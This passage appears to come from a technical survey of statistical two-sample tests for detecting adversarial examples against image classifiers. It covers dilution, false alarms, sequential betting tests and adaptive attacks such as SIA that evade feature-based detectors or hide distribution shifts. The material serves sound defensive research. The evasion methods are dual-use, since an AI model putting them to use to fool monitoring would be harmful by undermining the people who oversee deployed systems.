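These contributions add up to the whole batch's variance discrepancy. If the queries are more scattered than the reference images, B is less than A, and the most isolated queries contribute most. For example, if A = 0.5 and B = 0.4, a query with bⱼ = 0.2 contributes 0.03/m, while one with bⱼ = 0.6 contributes −0.01/m.

For PCD, the contribution is large when a query's response to noise resembles the responses of the other queries more than those of the reference images. The defender can combine the two contributions with the weights USAD uses for the batch, then sort the queries.

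Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only to the batch. The permutation test calibrates the total, not each query's contribution to it. Ranking queries by contribution always puts one first, even when the whole batch is clean and the test has raised a false alarm. An unusual but harmless photograph may also contribute more than an adversarial example with typical features.

The limit on single-input accuracy also applies to rankings. The other queries may help show what adversarial examples look like, but in the Gaussian example even a defender who knew both distributions exactly could judge each input with only 56% accuracy. Suppose half the inputs in a batch of 400 are adversarial. A test on the average score detects the attack 91% of the time. If the defender then inspects the 40 inputs with the highest scores, about 25 of them will be adversarial, compared with about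 20 if the 40 were chosen at random.

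## What a flagged batch tells the defender

In most experiments so far, a flagged batch meant an attack because the researchers drew images more or less independently, made each batch entirely clean or entirely adversarial, and looked at one test at a time. In real traffic, however, a few adversarial examples may arrive among many clean images, harmless changes may set off the test, queries may resemble one another, and the defender may run the test thousands of times.

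### A few adversarial examples among many clean images

If a share η of the queries is adversarial, the mean embedding of the queries is (1 − η)μₚ + ημₐ, where μₚ and μₐ are the mean embeddings of clean and adversarial images. The MMD is the distance from this mean to μₚ, which is η‖μₐ − μₚ‖. Dividing η by 10 therefore divides MMD by 10 and MMD² by 100.

The random variation stays as large as before. With n reference images and m queries, the difference between two sample means has a variance proportional to 1/n + 1/m. This equals 1/N, where N = nm/(n + m) is the effective sample size. Zhou and colleagues show that, up to constants and smaller terms, their two statistics miss at most a share β of attacks if

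N·η²·Δ² ≥ log(1/α) + log(1/β)

where Δ measures how much fully adversarial and clean data differ in the statistic. If the adversarial share halves, the defender needs four times the effective sample size. If it falls to a tenth, they need a hundred times as much.

The same researchers diluted PGD examples with clean images in batches of 50, using CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and a budget of 4/255. The tests flagged these shares of the batches:

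| Adversarial share | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | PCD alone | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 62.0% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34.4% | 80.6% | 35.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 19.6% | 27.4% | 14.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

When ten of 50 queries were adversarial, SAMMD flagged the batch about as often as it flagged clean ones. USAD did worse than the variance discrepancy (VD), one of its two components. At this dilution, the attack hardly changes the other component, PCD, so including it mostly adds noise. Using VD alone is still risky, since it missed two thirds of the fully adversarial PGD batches on WideResNet-28.

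VD also has a weakness that appears only in mixed batches. If V stands for the spread of the features, the spread of a mixture is

(1 − η)·Vₚ + η·Vₐ + η(1 − η)·MMD²

The last term arises because combining two groups with different centres adds spread. If adversarial features are more scattered than clean ones, this term makes the attack easier to detect. If they are more tightly clustered, it can hide the attack by offsetting their lower spread. For example, with Vₚ = 0.5, Vₐ = 0.45 and MMD² = 0.1, a fully adversarial batch has a lower spread than a clean one, but a half-adversarial batch has a spread of 0.5, the same as clean data.

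### Why longer batches are not enough

A defender might hope to compensate for a low adversarial share by waiting for more queries. But N can never exceed the size of the reference set, however large m becomes. Zhou and colleagues kept the reference set at 100 images, doubled the budget to 8/255, and measured the power of USAD on longer batches:

| Queries | Effective sample size N | 10% adversarial | 5% | 2% | 1% |
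|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 65.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | – |
| 100 | 50 | 83.9% | 27.3% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 67 | 88.9% | 31.9% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| 500 | 83 | 92.8% | 36.6% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 96.1% | 39.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Increasing the number of queries from 50 to 1,000 less than triples N, but halving the adversarial share requires N to quadruple. By this rule, 1,000 queries at 5% adversarial should be harder to flag than 50 at 10%, and they were. With 1,000 queries at 10%, MMD-DUAL had only 58% power, and SAMMD's power never exceeded 7% at 10%.

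At 1%, USAD barely exceeded its false alarm rate. If the rule holds that far, USAD would need an effective sample size of about 9,100 to match the 96% power it had at 10%. That means roughly 18,200 reference images and as many queries. With PCD's 200 noisy copies of each image, the queries alone would take 3.6 million passes through the classifier.

Single-input detectors also have this problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that if 1% of 1,000 queries are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false positive rate flags about 50 clean images, when only ten of the queries are adversarial.

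### Changes that are not attacks

Rejecting the null hypothesis implies that something has changed, but an attack is only one possible cause. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) gives examples of ordinary causes, such as a hospital replacing a scanner or a camera lens degrading.

Harmless changes can raise the statistic more than attacks do. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues found that blurring the digits raised the MMD above that of every attack, and subsampling the pixels raised it further, to 2.159. The strongest attack reached 0.603. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306, slightly more than FGSM with a budget of 0.07.

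The energy distance ranked these changes differently. It was 131 for unaltered digits and 214 for the strongest FGSM attack, but only 129 for blurred digits and 103 for subsampled ones. (The paper's text instead describes blurring as mainly increasing the energy distance.) The harmless changes that cause false alarms therefore depend on the statistic, and a defender can identify them in advance by testing the changes they expect.

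*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of detecting changes in image data. The best method took a classifier's predicted probability for each label and tested separately whether its distribution differed between the two samples, using a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. With 100 images, it flagged 43% of the samples containing FGSM examples and 67% of those containing moderately rotated, moved and zoomed images. These figures average over samples in which 10%, 50% or all of the images were altered.

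Some of the changes that a two-sample test detects do not matter to the classifier. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, each taken from a full circle of angles. When the reference images showed each object from one half of the circle and the queries from the other half, the test flagged the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also flagged the official MNIST test set as different from the training set, in which the 6s lean slightly further to the right. A defender who used MNIST's training digits as the reference set could therefore get an alarm from ordinary test digits, given enough of them.

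The moderate rotations and zooms were also natural changes, but they made the MNIST classifier less accurate, so an alarm about them would be useful even though nobody was attacking.

### How much change to tolerate

Zhou and colleagues tested VD and PCD on CIFAR-10.1, the later counterpart of CIFAR-10. With 100 reference images and 50 queries, VD flagged 9.75% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and PCD flagged 7.77%, against a nominal rate of 5%. Both flagged every batch of PGD examples. They then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged. At those thresholds, VD still flagged 99.93% of the PGD batches and PCD flagged 99.57%.

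This is encouraging, but the attack was easy to detect because every query was adversarial and the perturbation budget was 4/255, and the natural change was mild. To set the threshold this way, a defender needs examples of the harmless change, which they may not have until the scanner is replaced.

Larger batches make the problem worse, because a batch large enough to reveal a 1% attack also reveals small harmless changes. For example, the deep kernel Liu's team trained could usually distinguish CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10.

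Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether the two distributions are close enough, rather than identical. The defender chooses a tolerance and raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds it. The tolerance also determines the smallest attack the test can detect. If it is a tenth of the shift caused by a fully adversarial batch, an attack that makes up less than about 10% of a batch stays within the tolerance, and collecting more data will not help detect it.

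Updating the reference set with recent traffic accounts for gradual change, but that traffic may contain an attack. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes this problem for monitors that rank each new score among all earlier ones. After a change, the new scores gradually become part of the comparison set, so later ones start to look typical.

Human labels can help show whether the change in a flagged batch is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell the queries from the reference images, pick the queries it most confidently classifies as new, and ask a person to label them. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the change is harmful. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 images in the sample. The check would separate an attack from a harmless change of camera, but if the new camera also makes the classifier fail,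 someone has to look at how the images differ to tell the two apart.

Several newer monitors focus on harmful changes from the start. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is designed to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model perform much worse than under normal conditions. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and is meant to diagnose the harmful ones.

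### Queries that resemble one another

The permutation test's false alarm rate is guaranteed only if clean queries are exchangeable with the reference images. Suppose a batch of 100 clean queries contains ten nearly identical frames from each of ten video clips. The batch then holds little more information than ten independent images. In the earlier example with normally distributed suspicion scores, this raises the standard deviation of the batch average from 0.1 to 0.32, so the same threshold flags about 30% of clean batches instead of 5%.

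Gao and colleagues were concerned about dependence among adversarial examples, so they built two collections that they expected to be dependent. For one, they applied FGSM to the classifier's training images. For the other, they applied Square, the random search from AutoAttack, four times to each test image. They then measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel statistic whose true value is zero only for independent data.

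The adversarial collections scored slightly higher than the clean images. Clean images scored 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, while both adversarial collections scored about 2.24 × 10⁻⁵ at a budget of 8/255 and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 20/255. This is weak evidence of dependence. If the clean images are independent, their true score is zero, so the whole 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ is estimation error. That error grows with the spread of the images, and larger perturbations add spread. Four altered copies of one photograph should also resemble each other less as the budget grows, so a score that measured their dependence should have fallen, but it rose.

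Their second, more direct piece of evidence comes from drawing both samples from the same adversarial collection, which made the null hypothesis true. An MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel still rejected it more than 5% of the time. These rejections are technically false alarms, but they would be harmless to a defender because the batch is adversarial anyway. Dependence among clean queries causes the false alarms that matter to a defender.

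### The wild bootstrap

Gao's team replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which keeps the images in their original order and gives each one a random weight:

1. Generate a series of weights in which each depends on the one before: Wₜ = e^(−1/l)·Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l))·εₜ. Here εₜ is a fresh standard normal number and l sets how long the dependence lasts.
2. Do this separately for the reference set and the queries, and subtract the average weight from each series.
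3. Recompute MMD², multiplying the similarity of every pair of images by the product of their two weights.
4. Repeat many times, and flag the batch if the real MMD² is larger than about 95% of the weighted ones.

The weights average to zero, so they cancel any consistent difference between the samples and leave only random variation. Because neighbouring weights are similar, neighbouring images vary together in the simulation as they do in the data. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) proves that the weighted values approach the correct distribution as the samples grow, if the dependence fades quickly enough with distance in the series. This guarantee is only approximate for a finite sample, unlike the permutation test's.

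Gao and colleagues tried eight values of l between 0.1 and 20 and chose 0.2, which brought the false alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. At that setting, the correlation between neighbouring weights is only e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so SAMMD as they ran it made almost no allowance for dependence. This was reasonable for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no natural order. For video, a defender would need a much larger l. At l = 20, the correlation between neighbouring weights is 95%.

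The method also assumes that related images are close together in the series, which isn't true when four altered copies of a photograph arrive hours apart among thousands of other queries. If the defender knows which queries came from the same user or video, it is simpler to shuffle whole groups, because then only the groups have to be exchangeable. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated online data as an open problem.

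### A thousand tests

Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one batch in a thousand is adversarial and the test has a power of 91%, as in the example with batches of 100. At a significance level of 5%, a thousand batches produce on average about 50 false alarms and 0.91 correct flags, so fewer than 2% of flags point to an attack.

A stricter significance level reduces both false alarms and power. At 0.1%, the thousand batches produce about one false alarm, but the power falls to 46%. About a third of the flags are real attacks.

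A defender can also go wrong by testing the same stream repeatedly as it grows. After finding nothing in 50 queries, they may wait for 50 more, test all 100, and continue until a test finds something. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) compares this to a clinical trial that finds no effect in 100 patients and tries again with 200. A p-value is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. Each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall rate can be far above 5%.

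### Testing by betting

Sequential tests allow the defender to look after every query. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, turn the MMD test into a gambling game against the null hypothesis:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Using only the images seen so far, choose a function f with values between −½ and ½, and a stake λ between 0 and 1. The function is an estimate of the witness function, so it tends to be higher for clean images than for adversarial ones.
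3. Take a new reference image x and the next query y, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ·(f(x) − f(y)).
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 at a level of 5%.

If the queries are clean and independent, x and y are interchangeable, so f(x) − f(y) averages zero whatever f is. The game is then fair, and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise the average wealth would exceed 1. A defender who raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, rather than 5% for each batch. The test also needs no shuffling, which saves computing time.

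The time to detect an attack depends on how fast the wealth grows. Suppose each round's outcome is +1 or −1, and under attack the defender wins 60% of the time. The best stake is 0.2, and the logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.6·log(1.2) + 0.4·log(0.8) ≈ 0.020 per round, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 queries. If only a tenth of the queries are adversarial, the defender wins 51% of the time, the best stake falls to 0.02, and reaching 20 takes about 15,000 queries. This is a hundred times as many, so the 1/η² rule applies here too. Each round uses a new reference image, so the defender also needs about 15,000 reference images.

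In practice the defender doesn't know the best stake. Shekhar and Ramdas choose it with a method from online learning that performs tolerably even if an opponent picks the data. Xu and colleagues argue that this is too cautious for independent data. Another common method picks the stake that would have earned the most so far, but the early rounds used poor estimates of the witness function, so they are a poor guide to how well the current estimate will do. Xu and colleagues instead leave out each past pair in turn, re-estimate the function from the others, and calculate what it would have earned on the missing pair. They choose the stake that maximises average growth across the left-out pairs, and bet less when the estimate is uncertain. This gave more powerful tests on a range of problems. The false alarm guarantee holds whichever method the defender uses, as long as they choose the function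 and the stake before seeing the next pair.

Betting does not solve the problem of dependent queries. After one unusual video frame, the next will probably be unusual too, and a gambler who has noticed this can win even when there is no attack. Shekhar and Ramdas extend their test to distributions that change over time. To handle harmless drift with this extension, a defender would need a trusted stream of clean images that drifts in the same way as the queries.

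An attack that begins late is also harder to detect. In the coin-like game above, a defender who stakes 0.2 in every round loses about 2% of their wealth per round on clean traffic. After 1,000 clean queries, an attack would have to last about 1,000 more queries just to bring the wealth back to 1. Betting less when there is no evidence reduces the loss. The defender can also start a new game every day, in which case the 5% limit applies to each day separately.

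### Acting on an alarm

A false alarm does little harm if the response is to slow down a source for a minute, but a lot if the response is to shut down the service. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) gives the cost of preventive measures as a reason to control the false alarm rate. The best response depends on the cause. Collecting new data and retraining makes sense after a change of camera, but after an attack it could put the attacker's images into the training set. A first step that takes little effort is to label a small sample of the flagged queries by hand, starting with those that contribute most to the test statistic.

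The test may be better suited to vetting data than to monitoring traffic. Gao and colleagues imagine a company that pays many people to collect and label training images, while a competitor bribes some of them to slip in adversarial examples. The company can test each person's contribution against images it trusts. In a second scenario, a customer is choosing between several suppliers' models. A dishonest supplier trains its model on adversarial examples and then plants them in the customer's test data, so its model would score better than the others.

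Vetting contributed images avoids several difficulties of testing live traffic. The batches may contain thousands of images, there is no hurry, and the company can discard a whole contribution without knowing which images are adversarial. It would still need to allow for the number of tests and for harmless differences between contributors, who may use different cameras. If it tests 20 honest contributors at a 5% significance level, it should expect to reject one.

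All these uses are still proposals. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report running their tests on a live service, and their evidence comes from standard research datasets.

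## When the attacker chooses the distribution

A consistent test detects any fixed difference between two distributions, given enough data. But an adaptive attacker can vary the difference by studying the test, finding out the batch size, and then choosing a distribution close enough to clean data to pass.

### A new difference for every batch size

Suppose again that a detector gives each input a normally distributed suspicion score, and that adversarial examples score higher by an amount d on average. With d = 0.3, the test flags 91% of adversarial batches of 100, and this rate approaches 100% as batches grow. But an attacker who knows that each batch contains n inputs can choose d = 1/√n, which is 0.1 for batches of 100 and 0.01 for batches of 10,000. The test then flags 26% of adversarial batches, whatever their size. It is consistent against any fixed positive shift, but not against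 an attacker who shrinks the shift in this way as the batch grows.

As long as the attack succeeds, the total variation distance between the adversarial and clean distributions stays large, so the attacker cannot make them similar in every respect. The attacker has to remove the difference that the test measures while keeping the difference that the attack needs, and must stay within the perturbation budget.

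Let D be the smallest MMD from clean data that any successful attack can reach. For a bounded kernel and independent inputs, the effective sample size that guarantees a given power is proportional to 1/MMD². So if D is above zero, an effective sample size of order 1/D² is enough to detect every successful attack with that power. No batch size can guarantee this when D is zero. D depends on the classifier, the kernel and the attacker's budget, and researchers can only estimate it by testing against the strongest attacks they can find.

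The attacker also chooses what fraction of the inputs are adversarial. By the 1/η² rule, quadrupling both the batch and the reference set halves the fraction that can go undetected. The attacker can then get twice as many adversarial examples into each batch, but each batch covers four times as much traffic. A test can therefore slow such an attacker down even when it can't stop them.

### SAMMD and the retrained kernel

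Gao and colleagues argued that SAMMD, their test on the classifier's features, has a built-in defence against adaptive attackers. The defender trains the kernel on part of the suspicious batch, so the attacker cannot know the final kernel when building the images. They concluded that an adaptive attack could target only a version of the test with fixed parameters.

Gao and colleagues used PGD to build two sets of images against a fixed version of the SAMMD test. One attack only lowered the test's criterion, MMD²/s, and 89.08% of its images fooled the ResNet-18 classifier. The other also raised the classifier's loss, and 61.34% of its images fooled the classifier. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled it every time. Gao and colleagues reported that SAMMD still detected both sets, and that attacking the test made the images less effective against the classifier.

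These success rates are odd. An attack that only has to make images resemble clean ones can leave them almost unchanged, and the classifier would then have labelled most of them correctly. Adding the goal of fooling the classifier should also have raised the success rate, but it fell from 89% to 61%. The search probably did not find good solutions to either problem, in which case the experiment is weak evidence that none exist.

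The retraining argument also has a gap, because training SAMMD's kernel adjusts only two bandwidths and a mixing weight. The features come from the classifier, which stays fixed and which the attacker may know completely. If altered and clean images have the same feature distribution, changing the bandwidth applied to those features won't reveal a difference. The kernel's other component compares pixels, where Gaussian kernels had already performed poorly.

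### Matching a whole batch to clean features

Kaya and colleagues tested this possibility in 2022 with the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA). It alters a group of images together and tries to give each one the label the attacker wants while making the group's features follow the same distribution as those of clean images with the same predicted labels. MMD can serve as the measure of closeness between the two distributions because an attacker can follow its gradient, just as a defender does when tuning a kernel.

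Matching the features at just the last layer before the output defeated SAMMD, which flagged 1% of batches of 100 images. Tests at most of the earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100% of the batches. Kaya's team then matched the features at all layers at once. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, 97% of the images got the label the attacker intended, and tests at individual layers flagged 0% to 3% of batches of 100.

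Matching each image to one clean guide had failed, but this attack succeeds because it can use different guides for different layers. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a candle until the network labelled it a bow tie. The clean image with the most similar features was an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17.

The results were similar for other networks and for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs:

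| Data and network | Attack success rate | Flagged at the most sensitive layer, batches of 300 | Flagged by SAMMD, batches of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97% | 7% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94% | 4% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 9% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 100% | 6% | 2% |

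SAMMD used another 300 adversarial images in each case to tune its kernel. All these tests had false alarm rates below 5% on clean images, so most of the detection rates are close to the false alarm rates. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is the main exception.

Gao and colleagues were right that evading detection makes an attack less successful, but the loss was much smaller than their experiment suggested. When Kaya and colleagues put little weight on hiding, every image got the intended label and SAMMD flagged 20% of batches of 300. More weight on hiding gave the 97% success rate and 6% detection rate in the table. With the most weight, SAMMD flagged only 0.3% of batches, but the success rate fell to 58%.

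Hiding also required a higher limit on pixel changes and more computing time, though neither would deter a determined attacker. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 of its range, or about 8/255, whereas ordinary PGD needed only 0.02 to fool the same network nearly every time. Building 1,000 images took ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card, compared with a minute and a half for PGD.

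### Hidden from the features

The attack left adversarial and clean images with different distributions. The ResNet-50 misclassified 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. It gave 97% of the altered images a different label from the one it gave the clean version. The new label could be correct only for the 6% it had originally misclassified, so it misclassified at least 91% of the altered images. The total variation distance between the clean and altered distributions is therefore at least 0.91 − 0.06 = 0.85.

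Labelling 20 images by hand would still reveal this attack, since about 18 of the classifier's answers would be wrong. SAMMD rarely detected it even with 300 images.

A small difference also remained in the features. Kaya and colleagues found that SAMMD, given 2,000 adversarial images, half of them for tuning, flagged 78% of batches, with a false alarm rate of 4%. The best test at a single layer flagged 27% of batches of 1,000, but also about 8% of clean batches. Both kinds of test had detected standard attacks every time with 50 images. If power depends mainly on n·MMD², the attack reduced MMD² to less than a twentieth of its value for standard attacks.

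Because the attack minimises MMD, a test based on something else might have caught it. Kaya's team trained new classifiers to separate clean from altered images by their features at each layer, using 300 samples for training and 300 for testing. The best of these tests flagged 6% of the batches, about the same as the 7% for MMD. The team trained the classifiers after the attacker had built the images, so the experiment also tested whether a defender who learns from the suspicious batch has the advantage.

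All these tests used features from the network under attack. Kaya and colleagues did not try a deep kernel trained directly on pixels, which might detect differences that the network's features don't capture. On SVHN, such a kernel had detected ordinary attacks about as well as SAMMD.

### When the attacker does not know the model

SIA worked less well when the attacker had to build the images on one network and use them against another. The table compares it with PGD at a similar success rate, using CIFAR-10 and tests on the target's features:

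| Built on → used against | SIA success rate | SIA flagged, batches of 50 | SIA flagged, batches of 100 | PGD flagged, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → another ResNet-50 | 46% | 19% | 84% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 24% | 21% | 89% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 41% | 41% | 94% | 100% |
| VGG-16 → MobileNetV2 | 46% | 60% | 99% | 100% |

These detection rates are for the most sensitive layer, which a defender would not know in advance. On average across all layers, the tests flagged between 20% and 58% of batches of 100 SIA inputs. Kaya and colleagues tried combining the p-values from different layers, but in their white-box experiments this was no better than using the best layer alone.

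The transfer results suggest that a company could defend itself by running the test on features from a second, secret network. An attacker who matched the classifier's features might still fail to match the secret network's, as happened even between two ResNet-50s. The defence would work only while the network stayed secret, and the attacker could try to match the features of several substitute networks at once. Kaya and colleagues expect that methods for building more transferable adversarial examples would also improve their attack.

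Robust training also reduced the attack's damage and made the attack harder to hide, but SAMMD still missed more than half of the SIA batches. Kaya's team attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. With a budget of 0.03, SIA and PGD both succeeded 42% of the time. SAMMD flagged every PGD batch of 300, but only 37% of the SIA batches. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased SIA's success rate to 82% and its detection rate to only 46%.

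### USAD under attack

Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on USAD, which combines the variance discrepancy (VD) with the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD). Their attacker knew both the classifier and the test, and used PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic. They attacked VD, PCD and the combination separately, using CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and a budget of 4/255:

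| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | Ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VD | Adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | Ordinary PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| PCD | Adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | Ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

VD missed four fifths of the batches of ten when the attacker took it into account. PCD lost much less power. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily restore the normal spread of the features, but has more trouble making the features respond normally to noise while keeping the input misclassified.

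USAD's power of 99.8% with 20 images is surprisingly high, since its two components had powers of only 33% and 71% against attacks aimed at each one alone. The attack on the combination probably suppressed each signal less than the separate attacks did. Suppressing one signal may make it harder to suppress the other, which would be a real strength of USAD. The search may also have been too weak to suppress both at once.

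Two features of the attack suggest that its search was weak. All the iterative PGD attacks in the paper took only five steps, compared with 200 for SIA. Each step was a fifth of the budget, so an image could reach the edge of the allowed range but then had no steps left to correct its course. The attack's formula also adds up the classifier's loss over all images and subtracts the test statistic once, with no weight to balance them. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, changing that balance moved SAMMD's detection rate from 20% to 0.3%.

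Zhou and colleagues did not report how often the adaptive attack fooled the classifier, so the table doesn't show how much success the attacker gave up to lower the detection rate. The test would be much less secure if the attack still succeeded 95% of the time than if it succeeded only 20% of the time.

An appendix to the same paper describes a longer attack, which adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack to evade the detector and optimises each image for 200 steps. Against this attack, USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50 and PCD flagged 41.5%. Both rates are far above the false alarm rate, but USAD's is less than half its power against the five-step attack.

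The longer attack also made much smaller changes, so evasion may not account for the whole drop. The average straight-line distance between an image and its altered version was 0.072, or about a third of one brightness level per pixel value if the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values. Saving the image in an ordinary file rounds every value to a whole level, which could erase much of the perturbation. An attacker who has to upload files might need larger changes, which could be easier to detect.

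Neither experiment used SIA itself. If SIA made the MMD on the last-layer features exactly zero, VD would be zero too, because a difference in variance can be at most twice the MMD. If SIA only made the MMD small, the variances could still differ, by up to 0.063 when MMD² = 0.001. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with a budget of 1/255, VD flagged 26% of batches of 50 when the difference averaged 0.046 and 65% when it averaged 0.080. PCD might also catch SIA, which does not try to match how features respond to noise, but confirming this would require running the attack.

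Feng Liu co-wrote both the SAMMD and USAD papers, so the favourable evidence for the two tests does not come from independent groups. SAMMD looked secure when its designers attacked it, but failed a year later when another group did. USAD's results against adaptive attacks therefore warrant caution until other researchers have tried to evade it.

### Attacks on the tests themselves

Two-sample tests also have uses that involve no adversarial examples, such as comparing measurements in physics and biology. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, asked whether an attacker could take two samples from different distributions and slightly alter one of them so that such a test misses the difference. The attacker has no classifier to fool, so hiding the difference from the test is the only goal.

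They first showed that an attacker can limit how far the alteration moves the sample's distribution, so that the change is hard to notice. The idea is easy to see for a Gaussian kernel on pixels with bandwidth σ. Altering an image by δ moves its vector φ(x) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Averaging over all images gives

MMD(original, altered) ≤ E‖δ‖ / σ

Unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are about 20 apart in straight-line distance, so the median heuristic sets σ to about 20. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 1.74 per image, which limits the MMD to 0.09. For Carlini and Wagner's average change of 0.169, which got past the pixel test, the limit on MMD² is about 0.00007. Small pixel changes are harder to hide from tests on a classifier's features, because they can change the features a lot.

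Xu and colleagues also showed that small alterations can lower a guaranteed minimum on the test's power. Their attack searches for alterations that reduce the criterion the defender maximised when training the test. A second version reduces the criteria of several tests at once, so the attacker need not know which one the defender will use.

This joint attack was tried on six tests, including MMD with Gaussian and deep kernels and two versions of the classifier test, and many proved severely vulnerable. Running all the tests and raising an alarm if any detected a difference was not an effective defence, because the attack had lowered all their criteria together.

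Kaya and colleagues found that SIA could hide harmless changes in the same way. A test on a ResNet-50's features flagged every batch of 100 Tiny-ImageNet photographs with artificial snow added. After SIA altered the snowy photographs, the test flagged no batches of 300. SIA also hid the difference between photographs of two aircraft models, the Boeing 737 and 747. An attacker could therefore conceal a failing camera from a defender who relies on such a test to notice it.

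### Training the kernel against an attacker

Xu and colleagues proposed training the kernel on altered samples, much as robust training exposes a classifier to adversarial examples. If J is the estimated test criterion, S the reference sample and T the altered sample, the defender looks for the kernel k that solves

max over k of [ min over allowed T of J(S, T; k) ]

During training, the defender alternates between altering the sample to make the difference harder to detect with the current kernel and adjusting the kernel to detect it again. The resulting test was much harder to fool on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and usually kept its power against unaltered samples.

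The robust kernel had low power even without an attack on two other datasets, one drawn from a mixture of high-dimensional normal distributions and the other from particle physics. Xu and colleagues left this problem for future work. The experiments also tested for differences between ordinary datasets, so they don't show that a robust kernel would detect SIA.

Robust training prepares a kernel before the attack, whereas SAMMD adjusts its kernel afterwards. In principle, the defender does better by moving second, because they can respond to the batch the attacker actually sent. For any set of kernels and attacks,

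max over k of min over T ≤ min over T of max over k

where both sides refer to the same criterion J. The left side is the best the defender can guarantee by choosing first, and the right side is what they get by choosing second. But choosing second uses up part of the batch for training, and helps only if some available kernel can see the difference. Against SIA, neither SAMMD's adjustable bandwidths nor the newly trained classifier tests gained much from it.

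### Tests that tolerate corrupted data

Antonin Schrab and Ilmun Kim developed permutation tests for a related problem, in which someone may have corrupted a limited number of data points. The tests keep the false alarm rate within its limit whatever values the corrupted points take.

A permutation test that uses MMD with a Gaussian kernel can account for replaced images by raising its threshold. Suppose the reference set and the batch each contain n images, and an attacker can replace up to r of them in total. Replacing one image moves a sample's mean embedding by at most √2/n, so r replacements change the biased estimate of MMD by at most r√2/n. The MMD values computed after shuffling the images can change by the same amount, so raising the threshold by 2r√2/n covers the worst case for both.

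A two-sample test that tolerates a few corrupted images is useful if the attacker wants to cause false alarms, perhaps to make the defender switch the test off, or has slipped a few images into the reference set. It does not help to detect a small number of adversarial examples. If the test tolerates five corrupted images, it will, by design, flag a batch of five adversarial examples and 95 clean images no more often than its false alarm rate allows.

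The tolerance also makes the test less sensitive. With n = 100 and r = 5, the threshold rises by 0.14. If the average similarity between clean images is 0.5, the biased MMD between two clean samples of this size is typically about 0.1, so the allowance for corruption is larger than the ordinary random variation. Before adopting the tolerance, a defender has to decide whether false alarms or missed attacks are the greater danger.

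## Single-input detectors against an adaptive attacker

A company can use a batch detector to learn that it is under attack, but it needs a single-input detector to block the attack without blocking ordinary users. Many single-input detectors rely on the same idea as two-sample tests, that adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from clean ones. Some catch nearly all adversarial examples when the attacker ignores the detector, but almost none when the attacker takes it into account.

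### An extra label for adversarial examples

After their kernel test failed on single samples, Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra label for adversarial examples, called the outlier class. Their digit classifier therefore had eleven labels instead of the usual ten. They trained an ordinary classifier, built adversarial examples from its training images, and then trained a new classifier on the original images and the adversarial examples, with the adversarial examples labelled as outliers.

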